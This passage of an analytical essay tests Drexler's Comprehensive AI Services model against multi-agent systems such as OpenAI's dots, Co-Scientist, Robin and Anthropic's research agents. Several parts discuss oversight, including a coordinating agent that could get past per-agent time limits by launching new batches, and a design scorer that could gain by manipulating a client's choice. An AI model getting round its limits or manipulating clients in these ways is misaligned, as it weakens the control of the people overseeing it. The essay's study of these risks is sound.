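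### A large team of agents

Suppose the company next has two hundred agents search for protein targets over a weekend. A coordinating agent divides the literature among them and combines their findings. Each of the two hundred is easy to classify as a bounded service because it reads its share, returns a list and stops.

The team is harder to classify. A person chose the overall goal, but the coordinating agent wrote the goals for all the others. A one-hour limit on each agent limits the team to two hundred hours of work only if the coordinating agent cannot start more agents. If it can launch a new batch every hour, the team's total keeps growing even though each agent stays within its limit. Memory has the same problem, because a shared file can preserve the agents' findings and unfinished plans even if each agent forgets everything.

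Drexler objects to treating a group of agents as one big agent because a client can question individual members, including rivals that have reasons to disagree. In the weekend search, this objection holds only if the company's scientists can reach the individual agents and read their lists. If they see only the coordinating agent's summary, they are in much the same position as people dealing with a single system.

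Drexler also warned that services working closely together might develop agent-like behavior that nobody intended. A client should therefore ask the questions about the team as a whole as well as about each member. The weekend search is a bounded agent service because it ends on Sunday night and has a fixed total budget. It may also be a unified agent, if the coordinating agent holds the whole plan and uses the others only to carry it out. The case for calling it a combination of services is stronger when each member has defined inputs and outputs and could do its part for a different client.

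### An agent that acts unprompted

Dots, the personal agents that OpenAI introduced in September 2026, are harder to classify. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) presents them as competitors to Meta's agent, Muse. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* calls them "always-on agents built to handle everything", which does not describe a bounded task, but the examples are more specific.

According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot might notice that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. It checks whether the store matches lower prices and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. The user presumably wants to save money but never asked the dot to watch television prices. The dot chooses this job to serve the user's broad aim, but the job is bounded because it ends when the store pays or refuses.

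Other examples have less definite endings. A dot can watch for apartments within the user's budget, which makes sense until the user finds one. It can also help build a website and a launch video for a small business, then keep looking for possible customers as the business grows, a task that no number of customers would complete. OpenAI accurately describes such work as "ongoing responsibilities". Thesis9's *Does ChatGPT Plus Have a Dot Now?* (2026) notes that users can pause a dot at any time, but pausing only interrupts the work and does not determine when it is finished.

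Dots have broad permissions, with checks at certain points. Each dot has its own cloud computer, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and asks for approval before sensitive actions (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). Dots can also sign in to websites through a password manager, and purchases within ChatGPT need the user's approval (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). When a dot looks for ways to help in the background, it uses tools that can read the user's apps but not change them, according to OpenAI's launch page (quoted in Reynar, 2026, *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*).

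It is less clear what counts as "sensitive". In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot helps rearrange volunteers' shifts at an event. Moving somebody from Saturday to Sunday is harmless and easy to undo, unless that person has already booked a train. The budget is also uncertain. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz that dots need a lot of computing power. That gives the company a reason to ration it, but a ration for each subscriber would not set a limit for each task.

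Dots carry context between ChatGPT and workplace messaging apps, and OpenAI says they learn what matters to the user. "Learn" could mean that a dot keeps notes without changing its underlying model, or that it changes the model. If it only keeps notes, it is not an AGI agent in Drexler's sense, however independently it behaves.

Dots also start work unasked, an ability that developed in stages. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) described a feature that did research without a request but delivered only updates, leaving any action to the user. Dots can also act. Reynar repeats OpenAI's account of a dot that noticed its user had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it once he approved. At OpenAI, dots begin investigating as soon as a bug appears in the company's messages. The resulting repair could be the same one that the programmer requested for the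 dose calculator, with the same ending and tests, except that the dot noticed the bug instead of the programmer.

A dot is therefore best understood as a standing system that finds and does bounded jobs, along with some work that has no end. Drexler could fairly count the refund, invoice and bug jobs as services. He could also describe the standing part as a monitoring service that the user renews each month. For those jobs, renewal would probably lose nothing as long as the notes carried over. The search for customers could be stronger evidence against his view, because it has no natural end and each month's results may depend on contacts the dot began building long before.

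## Dividing a broad job into services: engineering design and cancer research

A good way to judge whether services can do a broad job is to divide it into parts, as Drexler does for engineering design in section 26 of his report and for biomedical research in section 28. Design seems at first to require an agent, because a good design system has to model the outside world, make plans and talk to people. Bostrom had warned that a system with those abilities might use people as unwitting tools.

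### One request, from conversation to product

Suppose the drug company needs to carry liver samples from hospitals to its laboratory, and asks for a light box that will keep them cold for two days. In Drexler's scheme, a conversational interface takes the request, along with any sketches or references to older designs, and returns an informal description of the box. The description should capture what the company wants, including things nobody thought to mention. Using a model that predicts human concerns, the interface might ask whether freezing would ruin the samples. The company's staff answer its questions and correct the description.

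Another system turns the description into a technical specification: the inside must stay at 2 to 8 °C for 48 hours in outside temperatures up to 35 °C, and the total weight must be below 6 kg. The specification should include every requirement that matters and no others, because each requirement rules out some designs. An engineer approves the numbers and can revise them later.

The specification then goes to a loop that generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the objectives and constraints. The objective here is to minimize weight. Thicker insulation weighs more but allows a smaller battery, so the loop tries many combinations of insulation and battery size. The lightest candidate might need a battery that airlines refuse to carry. The specification doesn't include this restriction, but Drexler wants the scoring to cover such tacit constraints too.

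The loop returns a few designs, perhaps the lightest, the cheapest and one that stays cold for three days, and the company chooses among them. Section 25 of the report explains how to avoid giving the system a reason to manipulate this choice. Suppose the company accepts a design with probability p, and the design is worth v if accepted and nothing if rejected. A system scored on p × v can gain by making a poor design sound attractive, so Drexler recommends scoring on v alone, which removes the reward for persuasion. He warns, though, that competition between developers may still favor advice that appeals to customers.

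A shared library stores the new design in an abstract, indexed form, so that a later design for a vaccine carrier can start from the same insulation. The library works well if later searches find the right designs. The company decides which of its own designs to share.

Before anyone builds the box, screening systems compare it with competing designs and report how it could fail or hurt someone. They work well if they find faults before couriers encounter them. Managers read the report and decide whether to go ahead. Once the boxes are in use, monitoring systems record failures, such as a latch that jams in the cold, and these records inform later designs.

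Separate systems develop and upgrade all of these services. Developers select those systems for producing components that perform well in design work, so effort spent on anything else counts against a system. No component has the job of improving itself or bringing about some state of the world.

Drexler regards the human decisions as part of the work, because designing something for people includes finding out what they want. He accepts that this will not prevent every harm, since people often want things that are bad for them, such as junk food and false but exciting news.

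Human engineers already organize design much like this, which is good evidence that services could. But design is a favorable case, with a fixed budget and a definite product. Success also depends on what information the services pass to one another. If the simulations show that cutting the cooling time from 48 hours to 44 would halve the weight, the engineer who set the time needs to know. A service that returned only the best 48-hour design would follow its instructions but omit its most useful finding. Drexler's scheme allows people to revise the specification, but somebody has to make sure the services report which revisions would be worth making.

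### The same functions inside one agent

An engineering agent would need all of these functions too. As Drexler again points out, "Hiding requirements in a black box does not make them go away." He considers how closely to integrate these functions a matter of convenience, which depends partly on how much people value being able to trace a fault to one component.

Section 38 adds evidence from a translation system that Google researchers described in 2017. A managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few small networks, chosen from a pool of thousands. The small networks all had the same design, but during training they came to specialize in different aspects of grammar and meaning. This arrangement increased the system's capacity up to a thousandfold.

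The example shows that division of labor can help even with a task that looks indivisible. But the specialists were parts of one network, and training determined what each did. The example is therefore at least as good an argument for building one system and letting training divide the work as for building separate services. Drexler is right that both arrangements need the same functions, but that doesn't settle whether the boundaries people can understand are also the ones that work best.

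### Who would cure cancer?

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the new name of the Singularity Institute), opened *The Value Learning Problem* with a superintelligent system told to cure cancer without harming the human. As Drexler quotes him, this instruction doesn't rule out stealing resources, filling the biosphere with robotic laboratories or kidnapping people for experiments. Soares wanted to show how hard it is to specify a goal safely. Drexler questions whether anyone would have reason to give the whole job to one system, and lists the roles that biomedical research and its applications involve:

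| Area | Roles |
|---|---|
| Scientific research | Developing techniques, implementing experiments, modeling biological systems |
| Research direction | Allocating resources, managing projects, competitors and reviewers |
| Clinical practice | Patients, physicians, health service providers |
| Oversight | Citizens' groups, regulatory agencies, legislatures |

AI systems could do much of the scientific research and project management. Most of the clinical and oversight roles belong to people and institutions that can refuse to take part. Drexler argues that their oversight "is not optional (it is part of the task)", because laws and institutional rules often require it for human experiments and treatment. AI could help by describing a research plan in terms of its likely effects on people and pointing reviewers to the parts likely to worry them.

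He finds it "difficult to envision" developers treating all of biomedical research, or even cancer research alone, as a single task for a generic system to learn. Even one new diagnostic test requires several kinds of expertise, and choosing between projects also requires weighing their costs and benefits to people. Developers can automate each task as soon as they know how, without waiting for the rest. Training one system on the whole job would require a measure of success for it to learn from, and cures take years to confirm.

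Language models weaken this argument too. Their developers did not train them on cancer research as a single task, but one model can now attempt many of the roles in the table. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* criticizes his report for neglecting foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then use for many purposes.

The table also has no entry for deciding whether the separate projects are together leading to a cure, though project management comes closest. Drexler would leave such decisions to people with excellent AI advice, but giving that advice is a much harder service to specify than running an assay.

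### Matching tasks to services

A job divided this finely needs some way to find the right service for each task. In section 39, Drexler suggests representing tasks and services as vectors, which are lists of numbers, arranged so that each task lies close to the services that can do it. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a task q and a service k, it is

(q · k) / (|q| |k|),

where q · k multiplies the matching entries and adds the results, and |q| is the square root of the sum of q's squared entries. A value of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means that they have little in common.

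Suppose we describe a task by three numbers: how much it involves chemistry, writing and the heart. A request to estimate heart damage from a batch of molecules might be (3, 0, 1). A service that predicts liver damage and writes a short report might be (3, 1, 0), and one that drafts trial protocols might be (1, 3, 0). Each vector has length √10, so the request's similarity is 9/10 to the liver service and 3/10 to the protocol service. Real systems use tens to thousands of such numbers, learned in training. The numbers could also encode the kind of output the client needs, how fast it must arrive and whether anyone's safety depends on it.

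The best match in this example is a predictor for the wrong organ. Drexler answers that a near match can be a good starting point for training a new service. If nothing comes close, the request goes to a service that builds other services, which takes longer and costs more the first time. Still broader systems for AI research back up that service. He pictures the services as tiles covering a space of possible tasks, with larger and slower tiles underneath to handle tasks the upper ones don't cover.

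Searching such a space is fast. Drexler cites a method that could find 100 close matches among more than 10 million vectors in milliseconds on a single processor, and Alibaba was already using it to recommend products. Recognizing when a close match is not good enough is harder. He suggests training the vectors so that distance predicts performance, but a new task has no record of performance to learn from. The liver predictor would return a plausible number for every molecule, and nobody would notice the mistake until they tested the predictor on compounds known to damage the heart.

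Matching also starts only after someone has described the task, so it can help the company find a heart-damage predictor only once someone has recognized that heart damage is a concern.

Some newer systems leave the matching to a language model. *El Agente Fármaco* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) describes an agent that takes a drug-discovery goal in everyday language, selects scientific tools, reviews their results and adjusts the next steps. The system's shared memory stores molecules and results with a record of how it obtained them, much as Drexler's library stores designs. One request can start calculations for a collection of molecules, without the language model having to decide separately on each compound.

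On 22 tasks, the system had a higher average score than either OpenAI's coding agent Codex or a model that simply called the tools, though another model did the scoring. The system also typically processed less text. In a comparison with an earlier expert-led project, it proposed chemically different molecules with competitive docking scores, which are calculated estimates of how well a molecule binds to its target. Aspuru-Guzik's results support the case for a shared library and specialized tools, but a good docking score doesn't show that a molecule would work as a drug.

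### Co-Scientist and Robin

Two systems, Co-Scientist from Google and Robin from the nonprofit FutureHouse, went as far as laboratory experiments. Both teams released papers in 2025, and Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that *Nature* published papers on both systems in May 2026.

Co-Scientist takes a research goal and returns ranked hypotheses with plans for testing them. As Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe it, a Supervisor agent assigns the work to six others:

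- Generation reads the literature and proposes hypotheses.
- Reflection reviews them for errors and novelty.
- Ranking compares them in pairs through simulated debates.
- Proximity groups similar ideas and removes duplicates.
- Evolution refines the leading candidates.
- Meta-review looks for recurring problems and writes the final overview.

This is close to Drexler's loop of generating and testing designs, except that debate largely replaces simulation. Nobody can yet calculate whether a drug will work in a patient the way an engineer can calculate whether a box will stay cold, so the highest-ranked hypothesis may just be the easiest to argue for.

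Oncologists chose five existing drugs from Co-Scientist's top 30 suggestions for treating acute myeloid leukemia, a fast-moving blood cancer. Three of the five inhibited leukemia cells in the laboratory. The team then asked Co-Scientist for drugs with no earlier preclinical evidence against the disease. Experts chose three, and one, KIRA6, had a clear effect.

KIRA6 looked best in one type of leukemia cell, where it reached half its maximum effect at 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 nanomolar in the non-leukemia control cells. But two of the other three leukemia types needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so the drug was more potent against the control cells than against those cancers. Co-Scientist had found an active compound worth studying, but the drug was still far from being a treatment.

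Another useful result came from a project on liver fibrosis, or scarring. Gottweis and colleagues report that experts selected three targets from Co-Scientist's treatment proposals, and that drugs aimed at two of them reduced fibrosis in small laboratory-grown liver tissues without poisoning the cells. One of the drugs already had US approval for treating a cancer.

Robin (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) does more of the research cycle, because it also analyzes the results and uses them to choose the next experiments. Within Robin, an agent called Crow writes short literature reviews, Falcon writes detailed ones and Finch analyzes data. The team gave Robin the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping cells behind the retina absorb and clear away material, then listed 30 existing drugs that might do so.

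The researchers tested the top five candidates, and one worked. Robin suggested a follow-up experiment on gene activity and a new round of drugs, and the researchers tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, a glaucoma drug approved in Japan. Finch calculated that it increased the cells' uptake 7.5-fold, but a human analysis of the same experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. Both analyses favored ripasudil, but the size of the increase would matter in deciding whether to pay for a clinical trial.

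### What people still did

Ghareeb and colleagues call Robin the first AI system to "autonomously discover and validate" a new drug candidate in this kind of cycle, but people did much of the work. They chose how many of the ranked drugs to test, ran every experiment and prepared some of the gene data before Finch analyzed it. They also used fluorescent beads instead of the material Robin had suggested for the cells to absorb, because the beads were available. Finch depended heavily on instructions written by experts, and Robin's experimental outlines weren't detailed enough to follow in the lab.

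With Co-Scientist, people set the goals, selected the candidates and ran the laboratory tests. They made the decisions that committed money and materials, which Drexler expected people to keep.

Robin's developers first let an agent decide which tool to call next. It almost always called the tools in the same order, so they replaced it with a fixed program. This supports Drexler's position, since the coordination was simple enough to write down in advance, but it also makes Robin a weak test of harder coordination. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes the hypotheses from both systems as largely straightforward proposals that a particular drug would treat a particular disease.

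Stanford's *The Virtual Biotech* describes a newer system that covers more of Drexler's table. A virtual chief scientific officer agrees on a question with the user, delegates it to specialist agents and combines their findings. A reviewing agent checks the methods and asks for more analysis where the evidence is incomplete. Scientific Computing World reports that Stanford deployed 37,000 AI agents to create the system. One project used records of 55,984 clinical trials to study whether drugs progressed further when their targets were specific to certain types of cell. Another proposed a strategy for treating lung cancer with an antibody that carries a drug. These analyses span genetics, cell biology and clinical evidence, but Stanford presents their findings as hypotheses that still need testing.

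People can do less of the work when experiments are cheap and safe. At Chalmers University of Technology, researchers combined language models with a laboratory robot called Eve to study brewer's yeast. In *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, Wik (2026) reports that the system chose questions, recommended experiments and evaluated the results with minimal human intervention. Medical research is slower and riskier. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) judges that evidence of AI completing the cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is still often anecdotal, and describes a future in which scientists continue to choose the experiments.

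### One model in several roles

All of Co-Scientist's agents run on the same general model, Gemini 2.0, and differ mainly in their instructions and tools. Robin also uses general models. OpenAI's o4-mini reads the literature and proposes hypotheses, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet judges them.

These roles are far from the separately trained specialists that Drexler expected, because the same model often does the reading, proposing and criticizing with different prompts. Separately trained specialists still matter for some predictions. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), for example, mentions tests in which the system uses AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures.

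The division can still be useful. In The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers develop AI scientists for therapeutic discovery*, Swanson said that the roles in the Virtual Lab, a smaller forerunner of the Virtual Biotech, work by "forcing [the system] to think from different perspectives". Gottweis and colleagues found some support for this when they varied the parts of Co-Scientist. Simulated debates improved the ranking of hypotheses, and giving the Reflection agent web search stopped the system from inventing implausible ideas that seemed new. But a single agent could also use web search, so only the result about debates is useful evidence about roles.

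Sharing a model makes the roles less independent. If Gemini has learned something false about a protein, the agent that proposes a drug and the agent that reviews it are likely to make the same mistake. Robin uses another company's model as a judge, which should help a little, but both models learned from much of the same scientific literature. Drexler hoped that competing services would check one another, but seven prompts to one model provide a much weaker check than seven separately developed systems would.

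Co-Scientist's agents share a model, which also makes it harder to say what a unified agent would add. One agent could perform their roles in turn, and it would then differ from the team mainly in how it passed information between roles and where people could step in. Co-Scientist does only part of a larger job, since people decide which drugs to pursue and whether the results justify going on. Gottweis and colleagues compared its hypotheses with those of single models on 11 research goals. Experts ranked Co-Scientist best, but its average rank was 2.36 out of 4, only slightly better than the 2.5 that random ranking would give. It also used much more computing power than some single models that did nearly as well in the automated comparisons.

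## Work that needs one view of the whole

Robin and Co-Scientist divide their work at points where one agent can pass something definite to the next, such as a list of drugs or a ranking. Ngo doubted that much difficult thinking can be divided this way. His example in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) is writing that essay. For most of the time, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind. That impression came from conversations and reading, drew on a wide range of other things he knew, and kept changing as he wrote. He could not see how several services would divide the task of understanding a high-level idea, or how a single service that did all the understanding would work with another that wrote essays.

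The liver programme could run into the same difficulty. Suppose its director comes to believe that the chosen protein matters only in patients whose scarring is recent. This belief affects which papers to read, which cells to test, which patients to enrol and how to interpret an ambiguous result. Any new result may change the belief. The director can write it down for the service that drafts the trial protocol, but has to guess which parts of it the protocol will depend on.

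Ngo's argument allowed for an advanced AI system to have parts, but he thought that training would find better parts than people could design, because people do not understand how the best cognitive structures work. He expected a system to perform worse if people had to specify, or even just understand, each part's role and its connections to the others than if it learned its own structure. He noted that systems trained as a whole were already outperforming others on the simpler tasks of 2019. He also anticipated the reply that learned parts are services too, and answered that by that standard the human brain would count as a collection of services, with each lobe being one.

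His objection is that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine "in a way that's competitive with unified agents". Only the difficulty of combining weak services bears directly on value. Drexler can always answer it by proposing a broader and more capable service for work that is hard to divide, but each time he does so he gives up some of the safety that made services attractive.

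### Broad knowledge for a bounded task

In section 21 of his report, Drexler accepts that some tasks may need broad, integrated knowledge of the human world. He returns to the translation system, whose task stays bounded however broad its knowledge is. If developers train it only to translate well, it doesn't need to do anything else.

Some of the research Drexler cites fits Ngo's picture of learned structure. Google trained one network to translate between 12 pairs of languages. The network had no more parameters (adjustable numbers) than Google's model for a single pair, and its translations came reasonably close in quality to those of the best single-pair models. Sentences with the same meaning produced similar internal encodings in every language, although no engineer had specified a common encoding. Drexler also expects the boundaries between areas of expertise to be soft. For example,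 a module for translating the history of chemistry should be able to draw on models trained on chemistry and on general history.

Drexler's argument therefore requires people to know what each service is for, but not to design or understand every connection between services. A company can order toxicity estimates and check them against known compounds even if it can't read the numbers that pass between the services involved. The comparison with the brain is weaker than it looks, because nobody can give one lobe of a brain a task and check the result.

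Translation is a favorable example, though, because Google had tens of millions of sentence pairs for its experiments and a bilingual reader can judge a translated paragraph in a minute. Nobody has millions of examples of drug programmes that a company rightly stopped or continued, and the results of such a decision take years to appear. Drexler leaves open how many other tasks resemble translation. He also relies on training for a single task to keep a knowledgeable system focused. A present-day language model learns many tasks and gets the current one from its instructions, so its bounds depend more on those instructions and its permissions.

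### A service that reads everything

One service could do all the integrating for work that is hard to divide. Shah made this point in reply to Ngo, saying that a service can have a broad understanding of the world and still be a service. The reply works well for the essay. A language model can now take in Drexler's report, notes on the conversations and a request for 1,500 words, then return a draft. Ngo was right that the understanding and the writing belong together, but the system that does both is a bounded service because it stops when the draft is finished.

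For the liver programme, the company could order a weekly review from a service that would read every assay result, invoice and protocol and return three pages on what had changed and what to do next. The answers to the questions for classifying a system are all reassuring. The company sets the goal, and the job ends when the report arrives. The service has an hour to work and can read the records but not alter them. Between reviews it keeps only its old reports. It does not retrain itself, and it starts each Monday because the company scheduled it. It is not a unified agent either, because it has information about the whole programme but no power to run it.

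Ngo's impression changed while he was writing, so a weekly review would have been too slow for him. Suppose instead that the services that design molecules, draft protocols and control the laboratory robots must all consult the reviewer before each step. The reviewer is then close to choosing the steps. If the company also lets it assign work and spend money, it holds the goal and the plan, and can use the services it directs for any ability it lacks. It is then a unified agent, whatever the company calls it. It could still have a budget and an end date, although keeping a plan on course for years is difficult in other ways.

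The reviewer became a unified agent when it gained authority over the other services. It knew just as much about the programme when it only wrote reports. Ngo expected Drexler to answer that even this coordinator could consist of bounded services, and he thought the real disagreement would then be about how well such a division could compete. Developers have since tried many ways of dividing the work.

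### Opposite advice from two companies

In June 2025, Anthropic described the multi-agent system behind its Research feature, which answers complex questions by searching the web and other sources. That same month Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published a post called *Don't Build Multi-Agents*.

In Anthropic's system, a lead agent analyzes the request, makes a plan and starts several subagents that search in parallel. The lead agent then combines their findings. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*, the system outperformed a single agent by 90.2 percent in the company's internal tests. The lead agent and the single agent both ran on Claude Opus 4, while the subagents ran on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.

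The system did best on questions that branch into many separate searches. *Anthropic: How we built our multi-agent research system* (Willison, 2025) repeats the example of naming all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The lead agent could divide the companies among its subagents, whereas the single agent searched them one after another and failed. The subagents could look up each board independently, so they had little to share with one another.

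The comparison behind the 90 percent gain did not hold computing resources equal. *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (2025), a summary of Anthropic's post, reports that the multi-agent system used about 15 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process) as a chat. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens used explained about 80 percent of the variation in scores. Much of the multi-agent system's advantage may therefore have come from reading more. Dividing the work could still have helped if a single agent could not have made good use of that much text.

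Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, based his argument on the opposite kind of work. *Cognition / Devin: Context Engineering Principles* summarizes his two principles. The first is to share the full record of an agent's work, because a subagent that gets only a short message will miss earlier decisions. The second is that actions carry unstated decisions, which may conflict. He imagined several agents building a copy of Flappy Bird, a phone game in which the player steers a bird between pipes. One agent might draw a background in the style of Super Mario while another made a bird that looked and moved nothing like the original, even though both had done their subtasks as they understood them. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), which reports a session with Yan, compares the problem to the party game of telephone, where a message changes as it passes from person to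 person.

Yan also described a division of work that developers had tried and mostly abandoned, in which a large model explained a code change and a small model made it. The small model often misread slightly ambiguous explanations, so developers moved towards having one model do both. In a passage quoted in *Evaluating the hype insights on multi agent system*, he observed that people are good at telling one another what matters most, and that this takes considerable intelligence. If he was right, work should become easier to divide as models improve.

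Cognition's later experience partly supports him. Ten months after the original post, Cognition announced that a narrower class of multi-agent systems now worked, in which many agents contribute ideas but only one writes. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) describes some examples, such as one agent reviewing code that another writes, or a small, fast model consulting a larger one on hard problems. In Anthropic's similar system, many agents search and one decides what to do with the results. Both companies ended up with a single agent integrating the others' work, which supports Shah's reply to Ngo more than it supports dividing the work equally.

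### One agent and four kinds of team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran the largest controlled comparison of single agents and teams of agents, in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They gave both the same tools, instructions and overall computing budget, and tested them on six sets of tasks using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. There were four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked separately and a program simply joined their answers. In the second, they debated as equals. In the third, an orchestrator assigned the work and checked it. The fourth also had an orchestrator, but its members could message each other directly.

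The table gives the average share of tasks completed by single agents and by the kind of team that did best on each set.

| Work | One agent | Best team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | +2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2% |
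| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39% |

These figures overstate how well teams would do in practice, because a client would have to choose the kind of team before seeing the results. Across every kind of team and all six sets, the average change was −0.3 percent. The results for command-line tasks and software repair are effectively ties, since each arrangement had only 20 problems per model and the gaps amount to one or two solved problems out of 160.

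Financial analysis gained most from a team of agents because its parts could be done separately. A single agent searched for news of a merger, then looked at the companies' official filings, and ran out of steps before it had looked widely enough. In a team, one agent covered regulation and news, another the filings, and a third the effect on operations. Each could read its part without a view of the whole, but the final judgment still needed one, so the orchestrator combined their findings.

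Using a team instead of a single agent hurt performance most on the Minecraft tasks, because each step depended on the one before. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and finished in three turns. A team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although the lookup was instantaneous and all three could see the inventory. The task needed almost no discussion, but the agents used much of their budget on messages.

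Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could complete about 45 percent of the tasks. In office work, though, the best team improved on a single agent that already completed 63 percent. If the tendency holds, fewer jobs will be worth dividing as models get stronger. This would fit Shah's expectation that structured systems come first on a given task and integrated ones overtake them later. The models in the experiment are now well out of date, so a task that favored a team in 2025 may not today.

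The Minecraft result is nearly a counterexample to Drexler's view. The single agent did the job, while the teams did much worse with the same models and budget. But a competent coordinating service would not have divided a three-step job among three agents, so these teams were hardly the best available combination. The single agent also had a bounded task and stopped when it had made the wall. Its success is evidence against dividing that task, but this does little to weaken Drexler's view because he never claimed that every task should be divided.

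These experiments bear on Ngo's claim that some work is better left undivided, but they don't test the value of a lasting goal. Single agents and teams ran on the same or closely related models, worked on the same finite tasks and stopped at the end, so the experiments could not have shown an advantage for an agent that keeps pursuing its goal after the job is done.

### Facts that never reach the decision

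A newer experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) comes closer to Ngo's concern. It uses a design from human psychology called a hidden profile, in which group members hold different facts and must pool them to make the right choice. Suppose four agents must choose between proteins A and B for the liver programme. All four know the same three facts in favor of A, and each also knows one fact in favor of B that the others lack. If all the facts carry equal weight, B wins four to three. But each agent starts with three facts for A and one for B, so each prefers A until the others share their facts.

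Anthropic ran 400 similar discussions for each model, on subjects such as hiring and investment, and had the agents vote at the end. Groups running on its Claude Mythos 5 model chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for groups running on the other models. A single agent with all the facts came close to 100 percent. The groups failed as human groups do, because members kept quiet about what only they knew or gave way once the others seemed to agree.

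This supports Ngo on conclusions drawn from scattered evidence. It is weaker evidence against services, because when all the facts fit into one model's input, the company can put them in a shared record and ask one service to choose. In a real programme the facts may run to millions of pages, and then even a unified agent has to work from summaries and may leave out the fact that matters. The gap between Mythos 5 and the other models also suggests that the losses from dividing a judgment can shrink quickly, though they had not disappeared.

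Searching for security flaws requires less communication. Anthropic had 45 agents examine 15 open-source projects, with a forum where they could coordinate and review one another's findings. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents that worked alone on assigned sections found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the team found were outside the core code that the separate agents were told to search, and within the core code the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The two searches had only 12 flaws in common. If one agent misses a flaw, the others can still find more, so agents can divide the work well with or without much discussion.

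The parts of a game have to fit together. When Anthropic told groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game within 12 hours, all the games were bad. Some groups had assigned roles and some had an agent as chief executive, but how they were organized made little difference. Agents running older models wrote conflicting code and abandoned much of it. Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly avoided conflicts by having each agent keep to its own files. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents often worked on the same files and still got most of their changes accepted. Anthropic attributed the bad games to the models' poor taste, which a single agent would have shared, so the experiment doesn't show that one agent would have made a better game.

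Larger teams can also waste effort. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports tests of web application development in which the number of tokens used per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose as coordination took up more of the work. A team of eight can still cost more than a single agent. For example, eight agents using 50,000 tokens each would use twice as many in total as one agent using 200,000, so a client would also need to know how much better or faster the team's work was.

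### Choosing the next experiment

Ngo's objection is strongest for judgment, such as deciding which experiment to run next in light of everything learned so far. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether this kind of judgment can be separated from the work it directs. Its eight tasks come from AI research and include selecting training data and training language models. A system called the Researcher describes each experiment in words, and a separate system called the Coder writes the program, runs it and reports the results. The Researcher never sees the code, but it can follow the measurements as they come in and ask another system about the Coder's progress.

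Each attempt ended after 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip used to train AI, or after 120 hours in all. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to act as the Researcher under the same limits and with the same Coder. They measured judgment by how much computing each side needed to reach a given score s:

multiplier = (expert's hours to reach s) / (model's hours to reach s),

where s is the final score of whichever side did worse. If the expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 17.4, the multiplier would be 40/17.4, or 2.3. That was the average for Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, against the best expert on each task. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably ahead, but by an uncertain amount. Its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'.

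The arrangement is close to what Drexler proposed, with a bounded job, a fixed budget and a defined exchange between two services. Jaffe and Sherburn found no evidence that it limited the models' judgment compared with the usual setup, in which a single agent both designs and runs experiments. This is some of the best evidence that services can share work that looks indivisible. But the services only separated choosing experiments from running them. One Researcher still read every report and chose every experiment, which kept the judgment in one place, as Ngo would have advised.

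The tasks also had clear scores and quick feedback, so the Researcher could see whether an idea had worked. Deciding which questions are worth studying is harder to test. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, for 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had given their preferences. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of the pairs, where guessing would give 50 percent. The researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77 percent of the time. The test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong, because it would be impractical to wait for both projects in every pair to finish.

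In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents whole research projects. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and assigned each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model use and further credit for computing. Each agent had to survey the field, choose an approach, run the experiments and write a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

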